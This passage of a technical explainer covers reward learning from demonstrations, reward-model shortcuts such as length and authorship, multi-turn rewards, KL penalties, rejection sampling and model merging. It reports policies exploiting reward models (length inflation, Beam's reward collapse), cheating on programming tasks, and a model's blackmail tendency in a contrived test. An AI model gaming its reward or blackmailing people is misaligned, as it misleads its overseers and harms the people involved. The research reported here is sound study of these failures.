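Here ∇r is the change in weights that would raise a reply's score fastest, y is the demonstration, and ỹ is a reply sampled from the current policy. Each update raises the demonstration's score and lowers the sample's. In the example, the policy at first picks the demonstrated reply a third of the time, so the upward push on that reply, ignoring the factor of 1/β, is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. When the probability reaches 79%, the push falls to 0.21. If the policy matches the demonstrations exactly, the two terms cancel and the reward stops changing.

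The full method works like this:

1. The current policy writes a reply to each prompt in a batch of demonstrations.
2. The reward model goes through a series of updates that raise the demonstrations' scores and lower those of the policy's replies.
3. The policy trains on the new reward.
4. The process returns to the first step with fresh replies, because the old ones no longer represent the policy.

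In their experiments with a separate reward model, Li and colleagues found that one round was enough, so they trained the reward model on the whole dataset before training the policy. They also describe a less resource-intensive version that calculates the reward from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate reward model.

To see whether this extracts more than SFT does, the researchers took a public set of comparisons and trained only on the preferred replies. On unseen pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected reply a higher probability, while both of their methods ranked the preferred reply higher. This is encouraging, since none of the models was trained on rejected replies. The method with a separate reward model also scored better than SFT on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the scores came from the same public reward model that had selected the training examples.

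The version that needs less compute brought small gains, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six public tests from 59.48 to at most 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that also contrasts demonstrations with a model's own replies, reached 61.02. The results support using this contrast but give little reason to choose one method over the other.

Later work has mostly kept the idea and trained the scorer and the policy together. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge model and a policy train on reference answers, and the policy's only reward comes from the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is the reference. The judge trains without labels showing which of the policy's answers are correct, so a rising reward can be misleading. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that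 the learned reward can rise while accuracy on unseen questions stays flat, so a developer needs an independent test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that the inferred reward can also reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Learning who wrote the reply

The main objection to all these methods is that a reward model can separate demonstrations from samples without learning anything about quality. Suppose the annotators always write "14:10" and the model always writes "2:10 PM". A scorer that checks only the clock format will label every training pair correctly. But it can't choose between two of the model's replies, because both use the same format.

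Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tested this in *Inverse-RLignment* with much smaller models trained on demonstrations by GPT-4. They built reward models from three kinds of pair and used each reward model to pick the best of several samples.

| Treated as better | Treated as worse | Risk of learning authorship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's demonstration | Reply from the original model | High |
| GPT-4's demonstration | Reply from the SFT model | Higher |
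| Reply from the SFT model | Reply from the original model | Low |

The SFT model's replies are closer in quality to the demonstrations, so the remaining differences are more likely to be habits of style. In the last row, both replies come from versions of the same small model, and the difference between them is largely what the model learned from SFT. The reward model in that row did best, as Sun and van der Schaar had predicted.

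GPT-4 then compared replies chosen by this reward model with those chosen by one trained on ordinary preference data. The model built without preference data won 42% of comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. This is a good result for a method that needs no preference data, though GPT-4 was judging models trained on its own writing. The remedy is also incomplete, because SFT copies style as well as substance. If the demonstrations always use the 24-hour clock, the SFT model's replies will tend to use it too.

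*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) provides newer evidence of the same gap. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write demonstrations for adults and for children, then trained a simple scorer to distinguish these from replies by a smaller OpenAI model. Given one of each, the scorer ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they used it to choose the best of 16 replies from the smaller model, the chosen reply beat a random alternative in 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. They suggest that the 16 replies were too similar for selection to help much. That may be part of the explanation, but we would also expect this result if the scorer had partly learned to recognise GPT-5.1.

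Neither experiment used human demonstrations, so neither shows how much a scorer would reward human authorship instead of quality. The problem could easily be worse with human demonstrations, since people differ from models in spelling, punctuation and layout as well as wording. A developer can test a scorer for it by collecting pairs in which annotators preferred the model's reply to the human one, because a scorer that relies on authorship will get most of them wrong.

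POLAR's first stage deliberately trains the scorer to recognise authorship, yet the scorer still works well, probably because of the second stage. In that stage, all three ranked replies come from one model, so the scorer can't use authorship to tell them apart and has to rely on whatever people preferred. Edited replies offer similar protection on a smaller scale, because the original and edited versions share most of their wording.

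### Length as a shortcut

Length is an especially easy cue to learn. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in three public datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers, Stack has comparisons of answers from a technical question site based on their votes, and RLCD has multi-turn conversations with better and worse replies written by a model.

After reinforcement learning, the average reply length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted replies into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within the bands accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD, and the rest came from longer replies.

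They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for approaching a target length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on a real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Choosing the longest of eight SFT replies did much worse on these two datasets, so the training must have changed more than length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so adding description was the easiest way to lengthen replies.

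The preference data itself favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer reply would match the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But most pairs were hard for the reward models to learn, and the few that they learned confidently tended to follow the length rule. The researchers tried three changes to the training data:

- They balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter replies won equally often at each difference in length.
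- They added mismatched pairs, in which even a rejected reply to the right prompt counts as better than a good reply to some other prompt.
- They kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and reply length, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
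|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Mismatched pairs were the only change that reduced the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy. After balancing, the WebGPT model was only slightly more accurate than chance. On Stack, however, a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judge preferred its responses to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the conversational dataset, both balancing and mismatched pairs made the final policy worse. The conversational format may not be the cause, since a model wrote many of RLCD's worse replies under instructions to be unhelpful, and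 those replies may be short in ways that balancing can't correct.

A reward inferred from demonstrations can have the same fault. The scorer built by Wiliński and colleagues uses eight measurements of each reply, including its length and another model's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so we can see what it rewards. In their main experiment, it rewarded length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. When the researchers kept the scorer fixed, the policy's replies grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and a typical reply came to outscore a demonstration about 92% of the time.

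The researchers tried two remedies, and both worked. The first was to retrain the scorer on the policy's latest replies. This kept the average reply at about 648 tokens, because length no longer identified a demonstration once the policy wrote too much. The second was to remove length from the measurements. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each policy to the starting policy, excluding ties.

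| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| SFT, then a fixed scorer that sees length | 58.1% |
| SFT, then a fixed scorer that doesn't see length | 83.7% |
| SFT, then a retrained scorer that sees length | 85.8% |

The fixed scorer undid most of the benefit of SFT. Removing length from its measurements was nearly as good as retraining and much simpler, but this is only possible when the developer chooses the measurements. An ordinary reward model takes the whole text as input, so it can always estimate length. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings won 75.9% of comparisons, while the learned scorer won 61.8%.

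HelpSteer2 handles length by scoring verbosity separately from helpfulness. A reward model trained to predict both scores can learn that a reply is long without scoring it as more helpful for that reason. Careful rating probably matters as much. The correlation between length and rated helpfulness was only 0.08 in HelpSteer2, down from 0.20 in the original HelpSteer.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Some correlation between length and reward may therefore be legitimate, and zero isn't necessarily the right target. For example, the traveller's reply should be longer if it has to explain why the 14:25 won't work. A sensible check is whether the reward model still scores the better reply higher when it is shorter.

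### Scoring replies in a conversation

A reward model for conversation reads the earlier messages along with the reply. Meta's 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue, while most of the public datasets Meta used had only one. Developers usually split a conversation by turn. A conversation with three assistant replies gives three contexts, each ending just before a reply, and the model scores one reply in each. When two candidates share the same history, the annotator's choice between them is not evidence about the earlier replies, so a developer shouldn't treat those as winners too.

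About 29% of HelpSteer2's prompts are multi-turn. Most came from ShareGPT, but for licensing reasons Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had their own model rewrite the earlier assistant replies. The new replies may not fit the user messages that follow them. For example, if a user wrote "the second one is too expensive" and the new reply offers only one option, the annotators have to rate an answer to a complaint that no longer makes sense.

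Wang and colleagues also had to settle clearer rules about conversation with their annotation supplier, such as whether a coherence rating should consider earlier turns and how to rate helpfulness when the instructions are unclear. After these and other improvements, annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing samples on which annotators still strongly disagreed raised it to 0.79. In all, the dataset excludes about half of the ratings.

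Replies to longer conversations got slightly lower helpfulness ratings (a correlation of −0.05). RewardBench's overall score doesn't separate single-turn from multi-turn prompts, so the 92.0% doesn't measure how well the reward model tracks a constraint across several messages. A developer could test this with pairs of replies in which one is better only because of something in the first message, such as the suitcase.

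References are also harder to use in conversation, because each reply in a demonstration depends on the earlier ones. If the policy has already recommended a different train, the demonstration's third reply may answer a question the user would no longer ask. The developer then has to give a scorer like POLAR a new reference, or keep the demonstrated history and let the policy write only the next reply.

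Scoring the conversation as a whole avoids some of these problems, because the score depends on whether the user ends up with the right train. However, a single score doesn't show which replies helped. If the fourth reply fixes a conversation that was going wrong, a careless second reply may also get credit for the success. Scoring each reply separately, on the other hand, can undervalue a reply whose benefit comes later.

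A clarifying question is the clearest example. Suppose the user gives the landing time and asks for a train but doesn't mention luggage. The assistant could ask whether there is a bag to collect, or it could guess and recommend the 14:25. A scorer given only these two replies may score the question 0.5 and the recommendation 1.5, since the recommendation looks more complete. With those scores, the pairwise formula predicts a 73% chance that the recommendation is preferred.

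To estimate what the question is worth, a developer can continue the conversation several times from each reply and score how it ends. Suppose half of all users have a suitcase. The question leads to a suitable train in 9 of 10 continuations and the guess in 5 of 10, for average scores of 0.9 and 0.5. If the developer subtracts 0.1 for the extra turn, the question still scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.5. But if nearly everyone travels with hand luggage and the guess works 9 times out of 10, the guess scores 0.9 to the question's 0.8, and the assistant should answer straight away.

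This method needs many continuations for each reply, and its results depend on how the simulated users behave. If the users volunteer everything at the start, questions will seem worthless. If they hold back too much, questions will seem more valuable than they are, and the policy may learn to ask unnecessary questions, a habit that Beam's developers had to penalise.

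## From demonstrations to policy training

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on replies it generates itself, so the SFT model it starts from strongly influences the result. The SFT model sets the policy's initial behaviour, and therefore which replies are available for a scorer to reward. In many recipes, a frozen copy of the SFT model is also the reference model for the KL penalty.

### What the SFT model makes available

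Many current recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

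Suppose a user asks for a speech for Maria's retirement party and says nothing about Maria. The best first reply may be to ask for a story or two about her, but the SFT model does this only 1% of the time. With 16 replies per group, 85% of groups will contain no question, and the policy can't learn from those groups that asking works better. If the SFT model asked 10% of the time, only 19% of groups would lack a question.

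*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, a 2026 study of models that work through a command line, reports that Qwen3-8B did worst when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. Narrow and diverse demonstrations gave similar scores after SFT, but the model trained on diverse demonstrations did much better after reinforcement learning.

A good score after SFT therefore does not reliably predict the final result. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three versions of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. They scored 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% after SFT, and 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training only on short examples can raise the SFT score but often leads to a worse final model than training on examples of varied length.

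The evidence on repeating the demonstrations is mixed. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate screens, the model given one epoch of SFT started reinforcement learning with lower rewards than models given more, but it learned faster and reached the highest reward. In most experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from several such studies that developers should judge a checkpoint by how well it can perform after further training.

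When Reflection AI trained Beam for conversation, it rewrote the reasoning in its multi-turn demonstrations to be more concise and less formulaic. The new SFT checkpoint scored no better than the old one on the company's conversation test, but its score rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. A developer choosing between two sets of demonstrations would learn more from a short reinforcement learning run starting from each SFT model than from comparing the SFT models themselves.

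### The InstructGPT objective

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to maximise this quantity:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β × log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × E[log π_RL(z)]

- x is a customer's prompt and y is the policy's reply to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the reply, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the frozen SFT model gives to it.
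- β sets the strength of the KL penalty.
- z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much the policy also practises predicting such text.
- E means the average, over prompts and replies in the first part and over pretraining passages in the second.

OpenAI added the last term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on public language tests.

The policy writes two speeches for Maria, each 200 tokens long. The first is a decent speech that the SFT model might also have written. The second is full of superlatives, which the reward model happens to score highly. The table uses a β of 0.1, chosen for illustration.

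| | Plain speech | Speech full of superlatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Policy's probability divided by the SFT model's | 55 | 3,000,000 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| Penalty | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Penalized reward | 1.60 | 1.01 |

The penalty reverses the order of the two speeches. A ratio of three million over 200 tokens requires an average increase in probability of less than 8% per token, so small changes in wording add up to a large penalty.

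The outcome depends heavily on β. With 0.01, the value Touvron and colleagues used for the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models, the speech full of superlatives would score higher, at 2.35 to 1.96. That value isn't directly comparable, though, because Meta standardised its rewards before subtracting the penalty.

The penalty also limits how common a rare good reply can become. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β) and then rescales, as in the inverse method for learning rewards. Suppose the SFT model asks about Maria once in 1,000 replies, and asking gets a reward 0.4 higher than any other reply. With a β of 0.1, the best policy would ask only about 5% of the time. To make the question more common, a developer has to lower β, raise the reward for asking or add demonstrations of it.

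A penalty can't correct a faulty reward. In Reflection AI's first attempt to train Beam for helpfulness, scores on its conversation test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second attempt, which used stronger judges and better replies for comparison, scores levelled off early. Scores rose throughout the third attempt, after the developers had removed the remaining ways to exploit the reward.

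### Rejection sampling in Llama 2

Reinforcement learning can also work by producing new demonstrations. For the first four versions of Llama 2's chat model after SFT, Meta used only rejection sampling, in a loop:

1. The latest 70B chat model writes several replies to each prompt.
2. The best reward model available at the time scores them.
3. The highest-scoring reply to each prompt becomes a new demonstration.
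4. Meta fine-tunes the next version on these demonstrations.
5. Annotators compare replies to supply data for a better reward model, and the loop starts again.

The gain comes from the difference between the best reply and a typical one. As the number of samples grows, the highest score rises while the median stays the same. A higher temperature also makes the replies more varied, and Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature changed from version to version. For a later model, with 10 to 100 samples per prompt, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3.

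Meta sampled replies for this loop only from the 70B model. It then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected replies, so one round of sampling provided demonstrations for several model sizes.

For the third version, Meta trained only on samples from the second. The new model was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all previous rounds, which it says fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

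Touvron and colleagues noticed the loss of rhyming ability by reading outputs, and they give no figures for either the loss or the fix. The likely cause is that Meta started each version again from the base model, so the third version could learn to rhyme only from pretraining and from the second version's winning replies. If few of those replies were good rhyming poems, fine-tuning would have done little to preserve the skill. Keeping old samples is an easy way to reduce this risk, but a developer should rescore them with the newest reward model, because the earlier one may have missed faults in them.

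After the fourth version, Meta applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, to the model produced by rejection sampling. With PPO, the policy writes one reply per prompt and is updated after each batch, so later replies come from an improved model. Rejection sampling generates more replies to each prompt, all from the same version of the model.

### Predicting what reinforcement learning will change

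If SFT settles most of a model's behaviour, a developer can inspect the SFT model and fix problems before the expensive stage begins. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, supports that premise for one model family. The researchers compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and finished versions were remarkably similar on tests of refusals, unsafe replies, cheating on programming tasks and several other behaviours. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other families.

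*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, whose checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning are all public. Habits from SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in the later stages, but they generally didn't disappear. The researchers couldn't find a simple way to predict whether a habit would grow or shrink.

Reflection AI found that the frequency of a behaviour in the SFT model was informative but could change dramatically. Its developers got better predictions by adding a second measurement, how much the reward favours the behaviour. They borrowed the idea from population genetics, where a trait spreads according to how common it is and how much advantage it gives. Their equation is:

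dL/dt ≈ 2 × c × g × f × (1 − f)

- f is the share of replies that show the behaviour.
- L is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(f / (1 − f)), and dL/dt is its change per training batch.
- g is the behaviour's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations higher its rewards are than those of other replies in the same group.
- c is a learning constant for the training recipe.

The equation follows from how GRPO works. If replies with the behaviour score g higher than the others, the group's average is f × g above the others. Replies with the behaviour are then g × (1 − f) above the average, and the rest are f × g below it. Each kind of reply affects the policy in proportion to how common it is, so the upward push on the behaviour is f × g × (1 − f) and the downward push on the alternatives is (1 − f) × f × g. These two equal pushes give the equation its factor of 2.

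Suppose 10% of replies ask about Maria, asking has an advantage of 1, and c is 0.05. The log-odds of asking rise by 2 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 in the first batch, which takes the share from 10% to 10.08%. The change speeds up as the behaviour becomes more common. The next table keeps c and g fixed and varies the starting share.

| Share after SFT | Share after 100 batches | Batches needed to reach 50% |
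|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | About 1,080 |
| 5% | 8.9% | About 250 |
| 10% | 31% | About 130 |
| 20% | 69% | About 65 |

If the starting share is 10% instead of 1%, the behaviour reaches half of all replies about eight times sooner. The value of c is invented, so the batch counts mean little in themselves, but their ratios don't depend on c.

The developers measured f and g from a few dozen groups of scored replies before reinforcement learning began, and fitted c on a single completed run. They also derived a version for the reward itself, in which the average reward rises faster when replies in the same group differ more in score. Across 318 training runs, the gains it predicted had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so it accounted for about 62% of their variation. A simpler predictor, the best score that the SFT model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46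 and accounted for about 21%.

The 0.79 applies to gains in reward, not to how often a behaviour appears. For behaviours, Reflection AI reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions. All the runs came from one company, but the result may still explain why the Tülu 3 researchers found no pattern, since they compared habits across stages without measuring how much each stage favoured those habits. It is also compatible with the Gemini result if Google's later training was nearly neutral towards the behaviours tested.

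### Adding rare behaviours and removing bad ones

Beam's early policy almost never abstained, and the equation explains why its developers added demonstrations of abstaining. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The developers dropped questions on which all 16 trial replies received the same reward, and made sure that the hardest remaining questions had produced at least one abstention.

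Before the training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the held-out questions that it declined at low effort. After it, the share was 12%. Beam's accuracy on held-out questions that it had known from the start stayed about the same.

Bad habits are harder to eliminate because, under the same equation, a behaviour changes more slowly as it becomes rare. With a c of 0.05 and a g of −1, a habit that appears in 30% of replies falls to 5% in about 210 batches but takes another 830 to reach 1%. Removing a habit from the demonstrations before policy training is therefore worthwhile, but deleting the examples that show it may not be enough.

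In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026), Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, using replies either from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from the models that had written Olmo's original demonstrations. The model trained on Gemini's replies often doubted that the year was 2026, while the one trained on the original replies didn't.

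Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a reply that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to just those prompts with the original ones removed the habit, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same for a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, where the 540 prompts that mattered involved role-play. They suspect the model still learns these traits from related behaviour in the remaining data. A third trait, expressing distress when the model was repeatedly told it was wrong, hardly depended on who wrote the replies. These results are preliminary.

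A developer should replace a bad demonstration with a good reply to the same prompt, preferably from a different writer or model. The developer can then check whether the reward favours the bad habit. Beam's developers used their equation's forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and formulaic structure.

### Rewarding a conversation instead of a reply

Scoring each reply separately can undervalue a clarifying question, such as the one about Maria, because its benefit comes later. Policy training can account for that benefit by rewarding the whole conversation.

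The simplest way to use conversations in reinforcement learning is to take an existing history and train only on the last reply. The policy then never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced a method called REFUEL that avoids this problem:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
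2. The researchers pick one of the policy's turns at random and return to the context just before it.
3. The policy writes a different reply at that point, and the conversation continues from there to its end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. The policy trains on the difference between the two scores, then repeats the process with new conversations.

The two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so on average the difference between their scores measures how much better one reply was than the other, including everything that followed. Training tries to satisfy this equation:

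(1/η) × [log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))] = R − R′

Here y and y′ are the two replies, R and R′ are the scores of the conversations that followed, π_old is the policy that generated the replies, and π_new is the policy being trained. The number η controls how far the policy moves in one round.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to ask about Maria first or to write a speech immediately. The conversation that begins with the question scores 1.8, and the other scores 1.0. With an η of 0.5, the difference of 0.8 becomes a target of 0.4, so the question should become exp(0.4) = 1.49 times as probable as the speech. If these were the only two options, its probability would rise from 50% to 60%. The method needs many pairs because a single pair is noisy. For example, the user might have been unusually patient in one of the conversations. The method doesn't need a separate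 model to estimate the value of each turn, which saves a lot of memory.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, with Llama-3.1-70B-it simulating the user. They compared REFUEL with REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of equation. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each model's replies above those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

| Method | Earlier turns in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of 5 turns |
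|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | From a dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | From the policy | Last only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | From a dataset | Any | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, two rounds | From the policy | Any | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no extra training | | | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Letting the policy write its own conversation history added about 2.7 points, as did training on every turn, and the two together added about 5. REFUEL's advantage appears only later in the conversation. It did worse than ordinary last-turn training on the first turn, but by the fifth it was ahead of a model almost nine times its size. With 500 prompts, the margin of error at any one turn is about 4 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. The test also used the same simulated user as training.

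In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested the same general idea on people. Their conversation reward is a task-completion score plus a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a length penalty. They score a reply by simulating the next few turns and calculating this reward for the resulting conversation. They also use the highest-scoring replies as demonstrations for SFT, much as in Meta's loop.

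The best version, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, reached 16.5% accuracy on hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. SFT on the selected conversations alone reached 13.5%. In a writing task with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than with assistants trained without this method. The user study is the strongest evidence because the simulated tests partly measured the interactivity that the reward had encouraged.

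### Credit for single turns, and better simulated users

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so several methods from 2026 try to combine it with feedback on each turn.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives a reward for every turn. In one maths tutoring conversation, the first reply, which dealt with an ambiguity in the request, consistently received the highest reward from the 20th training step onwards. Rewards for individual tokens fluctuated too much to be as useful.

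*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, freezes it and rewards groups of complete conversations with GRPO. The simulator also produces private thoughts and reactions, which become coaching notes on individual replies. The notes help supervise the assistant during training, but the assistant doesn't see them when it talks to the simulated user. A note might say that a speech for Maria was too formal, which a single low score couldn't convey.

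In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user can rate the assistant at every turn, and the assistant trains on the average rating. If asking about Maria gets ratings of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, while writing at once gets 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, asking has the higher average (0.8 versus 0.63) despite its lower first rating.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that training with unhelpful simulated users prepared assistants for such users no better than training with users whose messages arrived complete. The researchers simulated unhelpful users by removing some of the information from their messages before the assistant received them. Mixing the two kinds of user or increasing the difficulty gradually did not change the result. But the missing information was often necessary for success, so the assistant may have had little to learn from. If simulated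 users instead supplied the missing information when asked, the assistant could practise asking for it.

### Beam's tool-use tasks

Beam's training for conversation and safety used both kinds of reward. For general helpfulness, Reflection AI cut each conversation after the first user message and rewarded a single reply. For instructions that change during a conversation, the policy wrote only the final reply to a stored history. The policy had to conduct the whole conversation only in the multi-turn tool tasks.

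These conversations, which averaged about 13 turns, made up 59% of the tool-use tasks. In the other 41%, the user made one request and the assistant worked alone until it finished. Tasks offered about 62 tools on average, from a total of 1,107. The simulated user either followed a script or was a model that disclosed details when asked. The policy earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

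A simulated user gives the policy new ways to earn a reward without doing the work. The developers checked that the user could never reveal the expected answer and that the policy couldn't pass by leaving everything unchanged. They also removed tasks whose criteria required something the user never asked for.

After this training, Beam began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation, so the developers added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification instead. The developers set each penalty's weight according to how often the problems flagged by that grader matched human labels. Needless questions then became less common.

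### Merging Beam's two teachers

Reflection AI trained two specialists from the same checkpoint, one for coding, reasoning and other long tasks, and one for conversation and safety. It then trained a third model, the student, to combine their skills. The student writes a reply, and one of the two teachers gives its own probabilities for every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

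KL = Σ_v s(v) × log(s(v) / t(v))

Here s(v) is the student's probability for token v, t(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the student gives two possible tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 70% and 30%, the KL divergence is 0.087. It is zero when the two distributions match. InstructGPT used a KL term to keep the policy close to its starting point, but here the KL divergence is the only training signal.

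The teacher depends on the task. The coding and reasoning specialist supervises all maths and programming tasks, and the conversation specialist supervises all safety and ordinary chat tasks. They split instruction-following tasks equally and some tool-use tasks 60 to 40, with the coding and reasoning specialist supervising the larger share.

Demonstrations made this merging easier in two ways. First, the developers included the other specialist's demonstrations in the conversation specialist's SFT data and found that this made the student learn faster during merging, though they give no figure for the gain. This is probably because both teachers had learned the same formats and similar ways of reasoning, so the student received fewer conflicting signals when it switched between them.

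Second, the student began with SFT on both specialists' demonstrations and on new ones that the finished specialists wrote. The developers found these new demonstrations important for matching the teachers, but SFT alone left a gap, which training on the student's own replies mostly closed.

| Test | Coding and reasoning teacher | Conversation and safety teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
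| DeepSWE, programming | 43.4 | Not its task | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 62.2 | Not its task | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026, maths | 97.3 | Not its task | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking, customer service with tools | Not reported | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, reliable knowledge | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student lost a little on some tests and beat both teachers on others. Its largest gain was in customer service, which needs the reasoning of one teacher and the conversational skill of the other.

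The developers also tested whether the student had only learned to imitate one teacher or the other depending on the prompt's style. They hid difficult reasoning problems inside casual conversations and found no significant loss of accuracy. However, the models sometimes ignored a small change, such as a request for a different output format, unless the prompt had stronger signs of ordinary conversation.
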